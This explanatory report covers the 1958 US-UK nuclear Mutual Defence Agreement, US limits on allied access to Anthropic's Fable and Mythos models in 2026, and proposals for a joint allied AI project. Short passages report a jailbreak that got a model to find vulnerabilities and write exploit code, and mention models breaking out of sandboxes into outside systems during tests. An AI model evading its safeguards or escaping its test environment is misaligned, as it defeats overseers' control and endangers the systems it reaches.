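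Dulles told Macmillan in June that the amendments were "satisfactory though not quite what we had wanted", according to State Department minutes. The House passed the bill on 19 June, Congress completed it on 30 June, and Eisenhower signed it on 2 July.

The administration had started work on the agreement before it had the power to make one. Any agreement had to be before Congress for 30 days in 1958, or 60 days in later years, and the session was nearing its end. Christian Herter, Dulles's deputy, told the president they had to be careful "not to let word get out" that negotiations had begun before Congress had finished with the bill. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter* records that Eisenhower urged him to aim for 15 June instead of 1 July. This was a much smaller concealment than Roosevelt's, because Congress would still see the agreement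 and could stop it.

### The main articles of the Mutual Defence Agreement

Dulles and Lord Hood, the British minister in Washington, signed the agreement on 3 July, the day after the bill became law. Congress approved it on 30 July and it came into force on 4 August. Britain calls it a treaty, but in American usage it is an executive agreement that rests on an act of Congress, which gave it a much stronger legal footing than the Quebec Agreement of 1943 had. The new agreement was published, apart from some sections on intelligence, whereas the Quebec Agreement had been secret.

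Article II governs the sharing of information. Its first part covers defence plans, training, the assessment of enemy capabilities, delivery systems and military reactors. Under the second part, either government may share classified information about atomic weapons when, after consulting the other, it determines that this is "necessary to improve the recipient's atomic weapon design, development and fabrication capability". This wording is close to that of the American law.

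This was the exchange Attlee had wanted, but it left much to the Americans' discretion. The government that held the information decided whether the other needed it, so Britain gained a formal way to request information but no right to receive it. Once the agreement had run for ten years, either government could also end the exchange of information on a year's notice.

Article III provided for the sale of one complete submarine reactor and enough enriched uranium to run it for ten years. Admiral Hyman Rickover, the head of the American nuclear submarine programme, had proposed that Westinghouse, the reactor's manufacturer, sell one to the Royal Navy. He was tired of answering British officers' questions, which he thought were delaying the submarines that would carry the new Polaris missile. The British gladly accepted. The reactor went into HMS *Dreadnought*, Britain's first nuclear-powered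 submarine, and Westinghouse passed the technology to Rolls-Royce.

An amendment in May 1959 extended the agreement to cover non-nuclear parts of weapons and the transfer of plutonium, enriched uranium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the yield of fission bombs. The United States also made agreements with Canada, France, West Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Turkey within a year or so, but all were more limited.

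Britain and the United States settled the use of American weapons based in Britain separately. Britain had given up its wartime right of consent in 1948, and Dulles said in November 1957 that there was "no question" of other countries vetoing the use of American nuclear weapons. In June 1958 Macmillan and Eisenhower concluded the Murphy–Dean agreement. According to *A matter of joint decision*, a study of its origins, the agreement set out how the two governments would consult before using American nuclear forces based in Britain or British forces with American warheads. Later leaders updated and reaffirmed it.

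### The first exchange

American and British weapon designers met in Washington on 27 and 28 August 1958. Edward Teller and Norris Bradbury, who ran the two American weapons laboratories, attended, as did Penney and Cook from Aldermaston. The Americans described nine of their weapons and the British seven of theirs.

The Americans had expected to give much more than they received. They were particularly interested in Halliard 1, a three-stage bomb, so Cook changed the remaining British tests to include it. Macmillan noted in his diary that in some respects the British were further advanced than "our American friends". He had an obvious interest in believing this, but the Atomic Energy Commission also told the Joint Committee that some British advances would benefit the United States.

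A second meeting followed in September at the Sandia laboratory in New Mexico. Eric Younson, a member of the British delegation who handled much of the later exchange, recalled that the Americans asked for a recess after Cook described two British devices. They seemed surprised by how much the British knew about boosting. A British design for a six-inch nuclear shell also seemed to surprise them, because the smallest American shell was eight inches and a test of a six-inch design had failed.

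The Americans still had far more to teach. John Corner, the head of theoretical physics at Aldermaston, estimated that British scientists had gained two years of knowledge, though the estimate depends on how fast they would have progressed alone. Penney had wrongly doubted that the American team would be very helpful.

Britain's quickest saving came from the American W28 warhead. It was lighter than Britain's Green Grass warhead and used much less fissile material. The British adapted it to their own safety rules and called it Red Snow. A Yellow Sun bomb cost £1,200,000 with Green Grass and £500,000 with Red Snow.

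Britain also had plutonium to trade. Between 1960 and 1979 it sent the United States 5.37 tonnes of plutonium and received 6.7 kilograms of tritium and 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, much of which went into submarine fuel. In 1958 the Joint Committee had objected to an earlier version, under which the Americans would have paid $30 a gram for plutonium that cost Britain $12 a gram to make. The plutonium was a better bargaining asset than the uranium Britain had given up ten years earlier, because British reactors kept making more.

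### Why the Americans changed course

Eisenhower and Dulles decided on 22 October 1957 to ask Congress for a new law, before the first successful British hydrogen bomb exploded on 8 November. These dates count against the simplest version of the common explanation that the bomb restored sharing. The bomb mattered more afterwards, when it helped Britain pass the test of substantial progress and weakened the argument for secrecy. *The Long Wait* (1987), Timothy Botti's history of the negotiations, finds that British lapses in security seemed less important once Britain had developed the weapon itself and the Soviet Union appeared to be ahead. The quality of British work also helped persuade the Americans at the August meeting that they could learn from it.

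Britain tested a bomb in 1952, but that was not enough to restore sharing, and in 1954 Congress still allowed it no information on weapon design. Something else had to change, and the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik fits the timing best. Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower within a week of the launch, and within three weeks of it Eisenhower promised to seek a new law. But Eisenhower had wanted to share more with Britain since 1953, so Sputnik probably did more to make Congress listen to him than to change his mind. A congressional committee that had blocked the sharing of a submarine reactor in 1956 approved the exchange of weapon designs two years later.

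The United States also wanted missile bases. Its first intermediate-range missile, Thor, could reach the Soviet Union from Britain but not from America, and after Sputnik the public wanted to see missiles deployed. Dulles discussed completing the missile agreement at the meeting where he and Eisenhower decided to seek a new law. Britain's willingness to host Thor must have helped, but it doesn't explain why Britain received weapon designs. Italy and Turkey later took American missiles too, and neither got anything comparable. Macmillan had begun to discuss the missiles in March 1957, months before the Americans offered to change the law, so he was not withholding bases until they made that offer.

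Britain's position on nuclear testing may also partly explain why the Americans shared so much. They were considering a suspension of tests, which would have left Britain with a new and still imperfect hydrogen bomb. In a memorandum in ICAAD's archive, Dulles advised Eisenhower that British and French attitudes to a suspension would depend heavily on the prospects of amending the Atomic Energy Act. Britain used this leverage in August 1958, when Macmillan sought an assurance that the Americans would share test information before he agreed to a public statement on ending tests. Strauss told Eisenhower that they could share it. According to the summaries in the U.S. State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, Eisenhower then urged a "full and generous" exchange with Britain, only days before the designers met. By Botti's account, the Americans had expected to withhold information about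 hydrogen bombs for the time being, yet several of the nine weapons they described that month were hydrogen bombs.

Historians have also stressed personal ties. John Baylis, writing in 2008 for the agreement's fiftieth anniversary, attributes much of the success to Eisenhower and Macmillan. He also credits a group of scientists, defence officials and intelligence officers on both sides of the Atlantic who wanted closer cooperation and worked out much of the detail. Friendship with Plowden helped persuade Strauss. Baylis's evidence for the wider group comes partly from interviews and correspondence with British participants half a century later, and he concedes that its American members are hard to identify, because sharing secrets had been a crime. Friendship between leaders had not been enough earlier, since Churchill knew Eisenhower at least as well as Macmillan did and got much less from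 him.

These explanations work best together. Eisenhower wanted to share, Sputnik made Congress receptive, and Britain's own weapons let Congress make an exception for Britain without extending it to other allies. Missile bases and the test suspension gave the Americans further reasons to keep Britain satisfied. If Britain had accepted the American offer of 1949 and cut back its own programme, it might not have met the condition Congress set in 1958. But it would have had American bombs for much of that time and needed the designs less.

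### Dependence and the agreement's later life

Britain soon came to rely on the exchange, since it couldn't afford to develop a full range of weapons alone. It stopped making highly enriched uranium for military use at Capenhurst in March 1963. For years afterwards it processed imported uranium in Lancashire, shipped it to Ohio for the Americans to enrich, and flew it home in Royal Air Force aircraft. In April 1963, fourteen years after refusing to rely on American bombs, it agreed to buy Polaris missiles from the United States and fit them with British warheads. *The 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement and the 1980 Trident Decision* (2008) treats that purchase as an extension of the 1958 arrangements, and finds that both agreements were essential when Britain negotiated for the Trident missile in 1979 and 1980.

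Britain kept the ability to design and build its own warheads. Macmillan was determined to "stay in the nuclear club", according to the National Security Archive, and American officials correctly believed that the British wanted to be able to strike the Soviet Union even if Washington did not come to their aid. But British warheads relied on American help too. British scientists tested them underground in Nevada from 1962 until President George H. W. Bush halted testing in 1992. The CIA also noted in 1974 that Britain often could not legitimately pass on its nuclear and missile technology without American permission, because so much of it had come from the United States.

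The flow of information could also slow while the 1958 agreement remained in force, because each new subject needed the president's approval. Frank Panton, a British official who had worked on atomic intelligence in Washington, recalled that American presidents issued no new authorisations between 1965 and 1971 or 1972. In that period, he said, discussions in the joint working groups dried up, or the Americans kept to what earlier authorisations allowed.

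The exchange recovered, and between 2007 and 2009 staff from Britain's weapons laboratory made about 2,000 visits to American nuclear sites. The governments renewed the provisions on transferring materials and equipment every five or ten years, and each renewal went to Congress. *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (Butler, 2004) reported growing controversy over whether the agreement was legal. According to a legal opinion that year, renewing it would breach the duty to pursue disarmament under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The British government rejected this argument. The transfer provisions were due to lapse at the end of 2024. That July, the British government proposed removing their expiry date, and on 14 November the two countries extended the agreement indefinitely.

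## American limits on allied access to frontier AI models in 2026

The Mutual Defence Agreement covers nuclear weapons and submarine reactors but gives Britain no claim on American AI models. In 2026 American companies owned the most capable AI models, and the US government restricted foreign access to them several times, for allies as well as rivals.

These disputes over access were about using a model over a network or testing it before its release, not about giving an ally its weights. Government laboratories run such tests to learn what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. The US government blocked foreigners from using two models in June and asked companies to withhold new models from British testers in September.

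Most of these limits involved Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, two products of the American company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released both on 9 June and they share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos has fewer and is available only to organisations that have passed some form of vetting. Press reports disagree about the release date and how the two are related. A law-firm article on Mondaq dates the release of Mythos 5 to April, perhaps confusing it with an earlier Mythos model, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes Mythos as a more capable system on which Fable is built.

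| Models | Release in 2026 | Who could use them | Did Britain's testing institute examine them before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Fable: the public, apart from the suspension in June. Mythos: selected partners | Yes, at least Fable's safeguards |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Fable: the public. Mythos: selected American organisations | No, for Mythos |
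| GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI | September | The public | Yes |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Fable: the public. Mythos: organisations that apply and are accepted | Yes |

### The order of 12 June

Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous, mainly in cybersecurity. Anthropic says that before the launch, the US government, private testers and Britain's AI Security Institute spent thousands of hours in total trying to jailbreak Fable, which means getting round its safeguards. The British government set up the institute in 2023 to test advanced models.

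The US government's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, three days after the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend access to both models by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Mondaq reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

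The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic later wrote that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. InfoQ (2026) cited reporting that Amazon's own security team had taken the matter to the White House.

Anthropic thought this was a poor reason to withdraw a product. It tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this finding, but if the finding was right, foreign hackers could still get elsewhere whatever the order denied them.

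A jailbreak is an odd reason to restrict access by nationality, because an American could type the same prompts. The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers*, an article reprinted from The Economist, suggests that the administration probably wanted the models switched off for everyone and used the restriction on foreigners to achieve that. This is a guess, but it would explain why the government used an export law to address what it described as a safety flaw, since its own review scheme for new models was voluntary.

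### The legal basis

American export controls, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, require a licence to send certain goods or technology abroad. Under the "deemed export" rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as exporting it, which is how an export order could apply to foreign engineers in Anthropic's own offices.

The Bureau can require a licence for a particular product by writing to a single company, without publishing a general rule. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The Bureau had sent such letters to the chip designer Nvidia about exports to China. The Mondaq article treats the June directive as part of this practice, but says it was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. Earlier controls mostly covered chips and computing hardware.

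The Economist called the order's legal basis unclear. One difficulty is that a foreign customer who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, while the model stays in the data centre, so it is debatable what Anthropic has exported. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of asking a court to decide. Legion, a legal technology company, sued over its Canadian teams' loss of access.

On 2 June, ten days before the order, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of advanced models. It allowed developers to let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before release, and expressly ruled out any mandatory licence. Anthropic had given the government an early look at Fable but still became subject to a licence requirement. Other companies could conclude that cooperating with the review would not protect them, and that refusing might be worse.

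Anthropic wrote in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute, but that this order did not meet that standard.

### The refusal at the G7

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, a few days after the order. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption to restore access for British citizens and companies. According to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), the administration refused to exempt any ally. An unnamed official had told the New York Post that an exemption would be "completely illogical", and added, "It's America making sure the technology is protected."

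Human Events, a conservative magazine, is repeating one newspaper's account of what one anonymous official said, which is thin evidence for a decision by the whole administration. But the first organisations to regain access, on 26 June, were all American, which is consistent with that account.

The anonymous official's reason also differed from the one Anthropic had heard. Foreigners could regain access to the model once the company fixed a jailbreak, but a wish to protect American technology would justify keeping allies out even after the fix. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, publicly took the first view. InfoQ reports that he wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that "Fable goes back into general release". Sacks turned out to be right about Fable, but the official's explanation better fits the later treatment of Mythos.

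Even if Starmer had obtained an exemption, it might not have helped Britain quickly. Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones on 12 June, and it would have had the same trouble identifying British users.

### How the controls ended

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of American organisations. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to the company that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the order, he withdrew the controls on both models. His letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), removed the licence requirement for exports and for "deemed exports" to foreigners in the United States. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

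Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's help. It blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company made several promises as well:

- It would give designated US agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the safeguards for those models.
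- It would tell the government promptly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide a large amount of compute for government testing.
- It would work towards a common, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Lutnick presented the outcome as a matter of national interest as much as safety. He wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026) in Fortune. Anthropic made its commitments to the US government alone, though it hoped they might become a template for international coordination.

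Foreign users got Fable back, but access to Mythos remained limited. Anthropic provides Mythos to organisations that defend computer systems through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that it was still working with the government to extend access to the programme's wider group of "domestic and international partners". By then the foreign partners were no longer legally barred from access, but they were still waiting for Washington's agreement.

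Lutnick removed the licence requirement for particular models, but Commerce kept the legal power to impose it again. The department could restrict the next model with another letter, and according to the Mondaq article it will probably keep using such letters for new releases. Any foreign business that relied on an American model now had to plan for the possibility of losing it with 90 minutes' notice.

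### Pax Silica and what the allies could withhold

European governments joined Pax Silica in June, while the order was in force or their access to Mythos was still restricted. Pax Silica is an arrangement, led by the US State Department, for securing the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Membership did not exempt anyone from the order, which applied to every foreign national.

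The allies were committing themselves to help supply American AI in the same month that they learned how easily they could lose access to it. The two policies are logically compatible, since a government can want its allies' factories in a common supply chain and still want to decide who uses the product.

America's allies and partners control some things that the United States needs. The Economist's article in The Straits Times points to Dutch lithography machines, which print the patterns on advanced chips, and the Taiwanese factories that make the chips. It also notes that Anthropic attributes 80 per cent of its consumer use to people outside the United States, so a long ban would have been expensive for an American company. But it estimates that the United States has perhaps 15 times as much computing power as Europe.

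This leverage works slowly. If the Dutch stopped shipping lithography machines, the United States would feel the loss as factories failed to expand, but existing data centres would keep running. The United States can cut off access to a model the same day it decides to. Withholding machines would also hurt the Dutch manufacturer and its customers in allied countries, so a government would be unlikely to do it over losing Fable for a few weeks.

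The article predicts that the United States will eventually keep the best models for its own defence and intelligence, sell allies the next best, and sell everyone else a weaker version. It compares this with fighter aircraft, where the United States kept the F-22 for itself and sold its allies the F-35. Events after June partly followed this pattern, although Fable went to allies and most other countries on the same terms.

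### The White House and the partner lists

Until July, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their most restricted models, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, cites a CNBC report of 17 July that the government had begun to make these decisions through a programme called Gold Eagle, and that both companies now needed government approval for their lists of partners.

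The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's two anonymous sources disputed this. Both accounts could be right, because a company can legally ignore a request but knows what the Commerce Department did in June. The administration also reportedly asked OpenAI to release another model, GPT-5.6, in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations.

Allies complained about this before CNBC's report appeared. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the mood before NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. American agencies were already testing Mythos for cyber defence and digital espionage. European Union institutions had openly demanded access, but at first only a few countries, including Britain, were allowed even to evaluate the model. The summit's official agenda barely touched on the subject.

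The Europeans wanted Mythos because a model that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. A defender can repair a flaw before an attacker discovers it. The Economist's article argues that a small difference between models could be decisive if the attacker's newer version finds a flaw that the defender's older one misses.

Anthropic compared the models by asking them to rediscover 1,829 flaws that other people had already published. Mythos 5.1 found 78.3 per cent and its successor, Mythos 5.2, found 89.6 per cent, a gain of about 200 flaws in ten weeks. The test is a weaker guide to how well the models find unknown flaws, which are the ones that matter in an attack. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that the newer model roughly doubled its predecessor's results in Mozilla's scans (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with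 stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

However, a restricted model may not stay ahead for long. With its safeguards switched off, Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released three weeks after Mythos 5.1, found 81.3 per cent of the flaws. Ordinary customers get it with the safeguards on, so an ally would still have needed special permission to use it without them.

### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

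The AI Security Institute gets access to new models through voluntary agreements with the companies that develop them. The United States government has no obligation under these agreements, and a company that stops cooperating breaks no law. Until September 2026 this arrangement worked well for Britain, which has no major AI developer but had the best-funded government testing body in the world.

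Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the UK's safety testing institute test it. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that Anthropic had never done this before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, confirmed the exclusion in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chaired the House of Commons committee on business and trade. He wrote that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" (quoted in ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

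De Zoete also told Byrne that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In the same few weeks, then, British testers examined the newest model from one of the two leading American companies but not from the other. This counts against the idea that Washington had simply shut them out.

Foreign companies may have benefited from Mythos 5.1 while the British government's testers could not examine it. Anthropic gave only vetted users direct access, but the model also powered Claude Security, a service that scans code for flaws, which the company offered to all its enterprise customers. Those customers see the flaws the service reports but learn little about what other people might do with the model.

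Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. According to Mint, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out." According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

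The request was formally for a delay, but a delay could amount to a refusal, because the institute's tests are most useful before the public gets a model. If American testers took the full 30 days allowed under the June executive order and the company launched the model the next day, the British would have no time to test it before release. On 22 September, around the time of the report, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro reported that the institute would not be able to test the companies' new models, but neither company confirmed this.

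The official's claim about "every new frontier model" is hard to check. British testers worked on Fable 5 before its June launch and on Astra before its September launch. That could fit the policy if American testers had finished with each model first, but the official may instead have been describing a new practice as an old one.

It is also unclear whether the request explains what happened to Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* treats it as the cause. But Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to Bloomberg, and British officials quoted in the Financial Times at the time saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Since July, the White House had also had to approve the list of organisations that could have Mythos, and that requirement might have kept the institute out without a separate request.

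### The October reversal

Britain got its access back within weeks. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports this as the end of the American requirement. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* is more cautious, noting that Narayan did not list all the models and that ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access. Because ministers had played down the problem in September, they could not easily say how much of it they had solved.

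The Telegraph, which broke the news, credited Narayan's lobbying. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III that brought together ministers and technology executives. Press accounts describe persuasion and do not mention Britain giving anything in return.

The timing was awkward for both governments. Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Starmer as prime minister, had just told the United Nations that Britain could be an "honest broker" in writing global rules for AI, a role that would be difficult if British testers couldn't access the leading models. Trump had dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme" and had no obvious reason to help the institute become the centre of it. But American companies gained from having another skilled team look for faults in their models, several of which had broken into outside computer systems during tests.

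NDTV Profit reports that when Narayan was asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country dependent on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed" about how permanent any outcome was. He based his confidence on "the conversations we've had". The institute's position therefore still depended on the goodwill of the companies and of an administration that had already changed its mind once.

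It held for the next important release, when Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Help Net Security reported that the institute had tested the underlying model beforehand, as had the American evaluator METR and another outside body, Frontier Design. Anthropic had also widened access to Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply through the company's verification programmes.

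The institute can test Mythos and warn ministers about what the model might do to a hospital's computers, but this access does not entitle the hospital to run Mythos on its own software. Narayan mentioned two government pilots that had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weaknesses, so British officials did have some frontier AI tools for defence in October, though on terms that others set.

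### Model weights and the November rule

The US government treated model weights differently from the use and testing of models. In January 2025 President Joe Biden's administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere and put the weights of the most advanced models under export control. The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule but left it in the regulations for more than a year.

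It formally withdrew the rule in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the replacement took effect on 19 November and removed the control on model weights. On paper, American companies became freer to send weights abroad in the same year that the government stopped foreigners from using one of those models.

This probably made no difference to any ally. Companies keep the weights of their best models to themselves for commercial reasons, and the government could still write to a company to stop a particular transfer, as the Commerce Department did in June.

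The new rule is mainly about chips. The Commerce Department bureau that issued it says it is meant to stop companies from getting round existing controls by renting computing power in third countries (BIS 2026). A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence for advanced American chips if it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule also adds licence requirements for several countries that are not American adversaries, including Singapore, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Chip designers based in Israel, a close American partner, lost an easy way to have their chips made.

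Most European allies fared better because the rule replaced the worldwide licence requirement for chips with narrower ones, so a British or French data centre could expect fewer formalities when buying American chips at the end of 2026. To run Mythos on those chips, the data centre would still need Anthropic to supply the weights or host the model there. Any plan for a joint AI project would have to settle who could make Anthropic do either.

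## Proposals for an allied AI project and what they promise members

In 2026 America's allies used frontier models on terms that American companies and the US government could change within hours. In a joint project, the allies would help build the models and have some claim on the results. In October 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). By then researchers had published several designs for a joint project. Four of them differ mainly in whether the United States is a member and in what the other members could do if the host kept the results for itself.

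### What members would pool

Pooling compute makes sense mostly for training, because training costs the same however many countries share the model. The cost of running the model rises with use, so each country can pay for its own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that the leading training run would cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster of chips would cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. These projections extrapolate from past growth, and one forecast cited in the paper puts the cost of a cluster in 2028 at hundreds of billions of dollars.

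Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the inputs to AI come from many countries. Once a supplier has delivered, it can withhold only future deliveries.

| Input | Who could supply it | What the supplier could withhold later |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | American designers such as Nvidia, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC | The next generation of chips |
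| Chip-making machines | ASML in the Netherlands, with other parts of the supply chain in Japan, South Korea and Germany | New machines |
| Power and sites | The United States, and countries with cheap electricity such as Canada and France | Electricity for data centres on its own territory |
| Money | All members, probably by borrowing | Later instalments |
| Staff | American companies, and researchers from Britain, Canada and elsewhere | Its citizens' future work, if it could persuade them to leave |

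The allies' existing chips would add little to an American project. According to Abecassis and colleagues, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in October 2025, and the rest of the G7 had 79,000 between them, about 7 per cent of the American total. Allies have more to offer in machines, money, skilled people and data centres they have yet to build.

Members could in theory keep their chips at home and link their data centres over a network, but this slows training. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train that way. A pool would therefore probably put most of its chips in a few very large data centres, which some country would have to host. Training would produce the finished weights on those chips, so unless the members arranged otherwise, the host would end up with both the computers and the model.

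### Belfield's American-led partnership

In a paper dated September 2024 that appeared online in July 2025, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes that the United States lead a project with other liberal democracies: Britain, some European members of NATO, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies such as Nvidia, ASML, TSMC, OpenAI and Anthropic would take part as partners. The governments would commit in advance to buying the next generation of AI chips, build one large cluster and train a model on it. If that went well, they would decide every year or two whether to pay for a bigger cluster.

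Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting its allies. He considers voting and consensus, but thinks either could cause gridlock or let the allies outvote the US. The clusters would be in the US, and American security agencies would guard them and vet the staff. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries are in three tiers that reflect how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how soon they get the aircraft.

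He suggests two ways to give members access to the model. People in member countries could send requests to a central service, much as they use American models now. Or the project could transfer the model's weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, with inspectors to check that nobody copied the model or retrained it for dangerous purposes. A transfer would be worth much more to an ally, because the licence holder would still have a working model if Washington stopped cooperating, though it would not get the next model.

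If the United States stopped sharing, Belfield says the allies could leave and take their chip factories, researchers and cheap electricity into a project of their own. He calls this very much a second-best option and doubts that it is fully credible, because the East Asian allies rely on American protection against China. Leaving would be even harder in the later stages of his plan. He suggests that chip companies might eventually sell their most advanced chips only to the joint project, so a member that left would have no cluster and might be unable to buy the chips for one. The allies' best protection is probably the staged funding, since they could refuse to pay for the next cluster.

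### Whether the Manhattan Project excluded its allies

Belfield contrasts the partnership he proposes with the Manhattan Project, in which he says "no decision-making or access was given to allies". In a footnote he acknowledges that Britain and Canada had "some limited participation", but says they mainly handed over research and some scientists to "a US-only project". He adds that the Americans excluded them from decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

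The wartime record contradicts much of this. Britain and Canada held three of the six seats on the Combined Policy Committee. The Americans needed Britain's consent to use the bomb, and they asked for it in 1945. The three countries bought uranium together, with Britain and Canada paying half. Several British scientists led research groups at Los Alamos, where the most secret part of the work was done.

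Belfield is more accurate about how the project ran day to day. The committee met only eight times in two years, Groves controlled most of what the British learned, and the Americans kept them almost entirely out of the Hanford plutonium plant. He is also right that the Americans denied the allies the bomb after the war, at least until they offered Britain some bombs in 1949 and began sharing designs in 1958.

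The mistake affects Belfield's argument, because he uses the Manhattan Project as an example of a closed national project and expects an AI project that consults allies to behave differently. But the Manhattan Project did consult allies, and on paper Britain had a stronger right than any he would give them. It was therefore the kind of partnership he recommends, and its allied members still lost access.

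### Forethought's plan and its draft treaty

Forethought tries harder than Belfield to stop the United States from keeping AGI for itself. Besides the United States, the founding members of its proposed project would be Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with the United States, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. The proposal leaves out Taiwan to improve the chances that China will join later. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build the models, and would own the results. That would settle who could order a company to hand over a model. Allied governments cannot give such an order now.

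Members would invest in proportion to their shares. The United States would have 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would get 10 per cent, and other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. The United States could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Forethought thinks most of the benefit of an international project comes from giving allies a say in a few decisions like these.

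The plain-English treaty at the end of the plan is weaker than the plan itself because it keeps the two-thirds vote but omits the requirement that the founders agree separately. The vote alone might not protect the allies at first. Companies cannot vote, so the founders might hold all the votes until other countries bought shares. In that case, the United States would have 52 of the 67 votes, or 78 per cent, and could make even major decisions alone. The draft does not say whether unsold shares count towards the total.

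The draft treaty also promises members only limited access to the project's models. Members would receive a share of the profits, a vote and the right to buy frontier chips. Like non-members in good standing, they could pay to use whatever models the project chose to offer, but they would have no right to the best model or to a copy of its weights. The list of major decisions does not include cutting off a member's access, so the United States might be able to do that alone, unless doing so counted as enforcing the agreement. In return, members would need the project's approval before training any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. A member that lost access would therefore have little recent experience of building frontier models.

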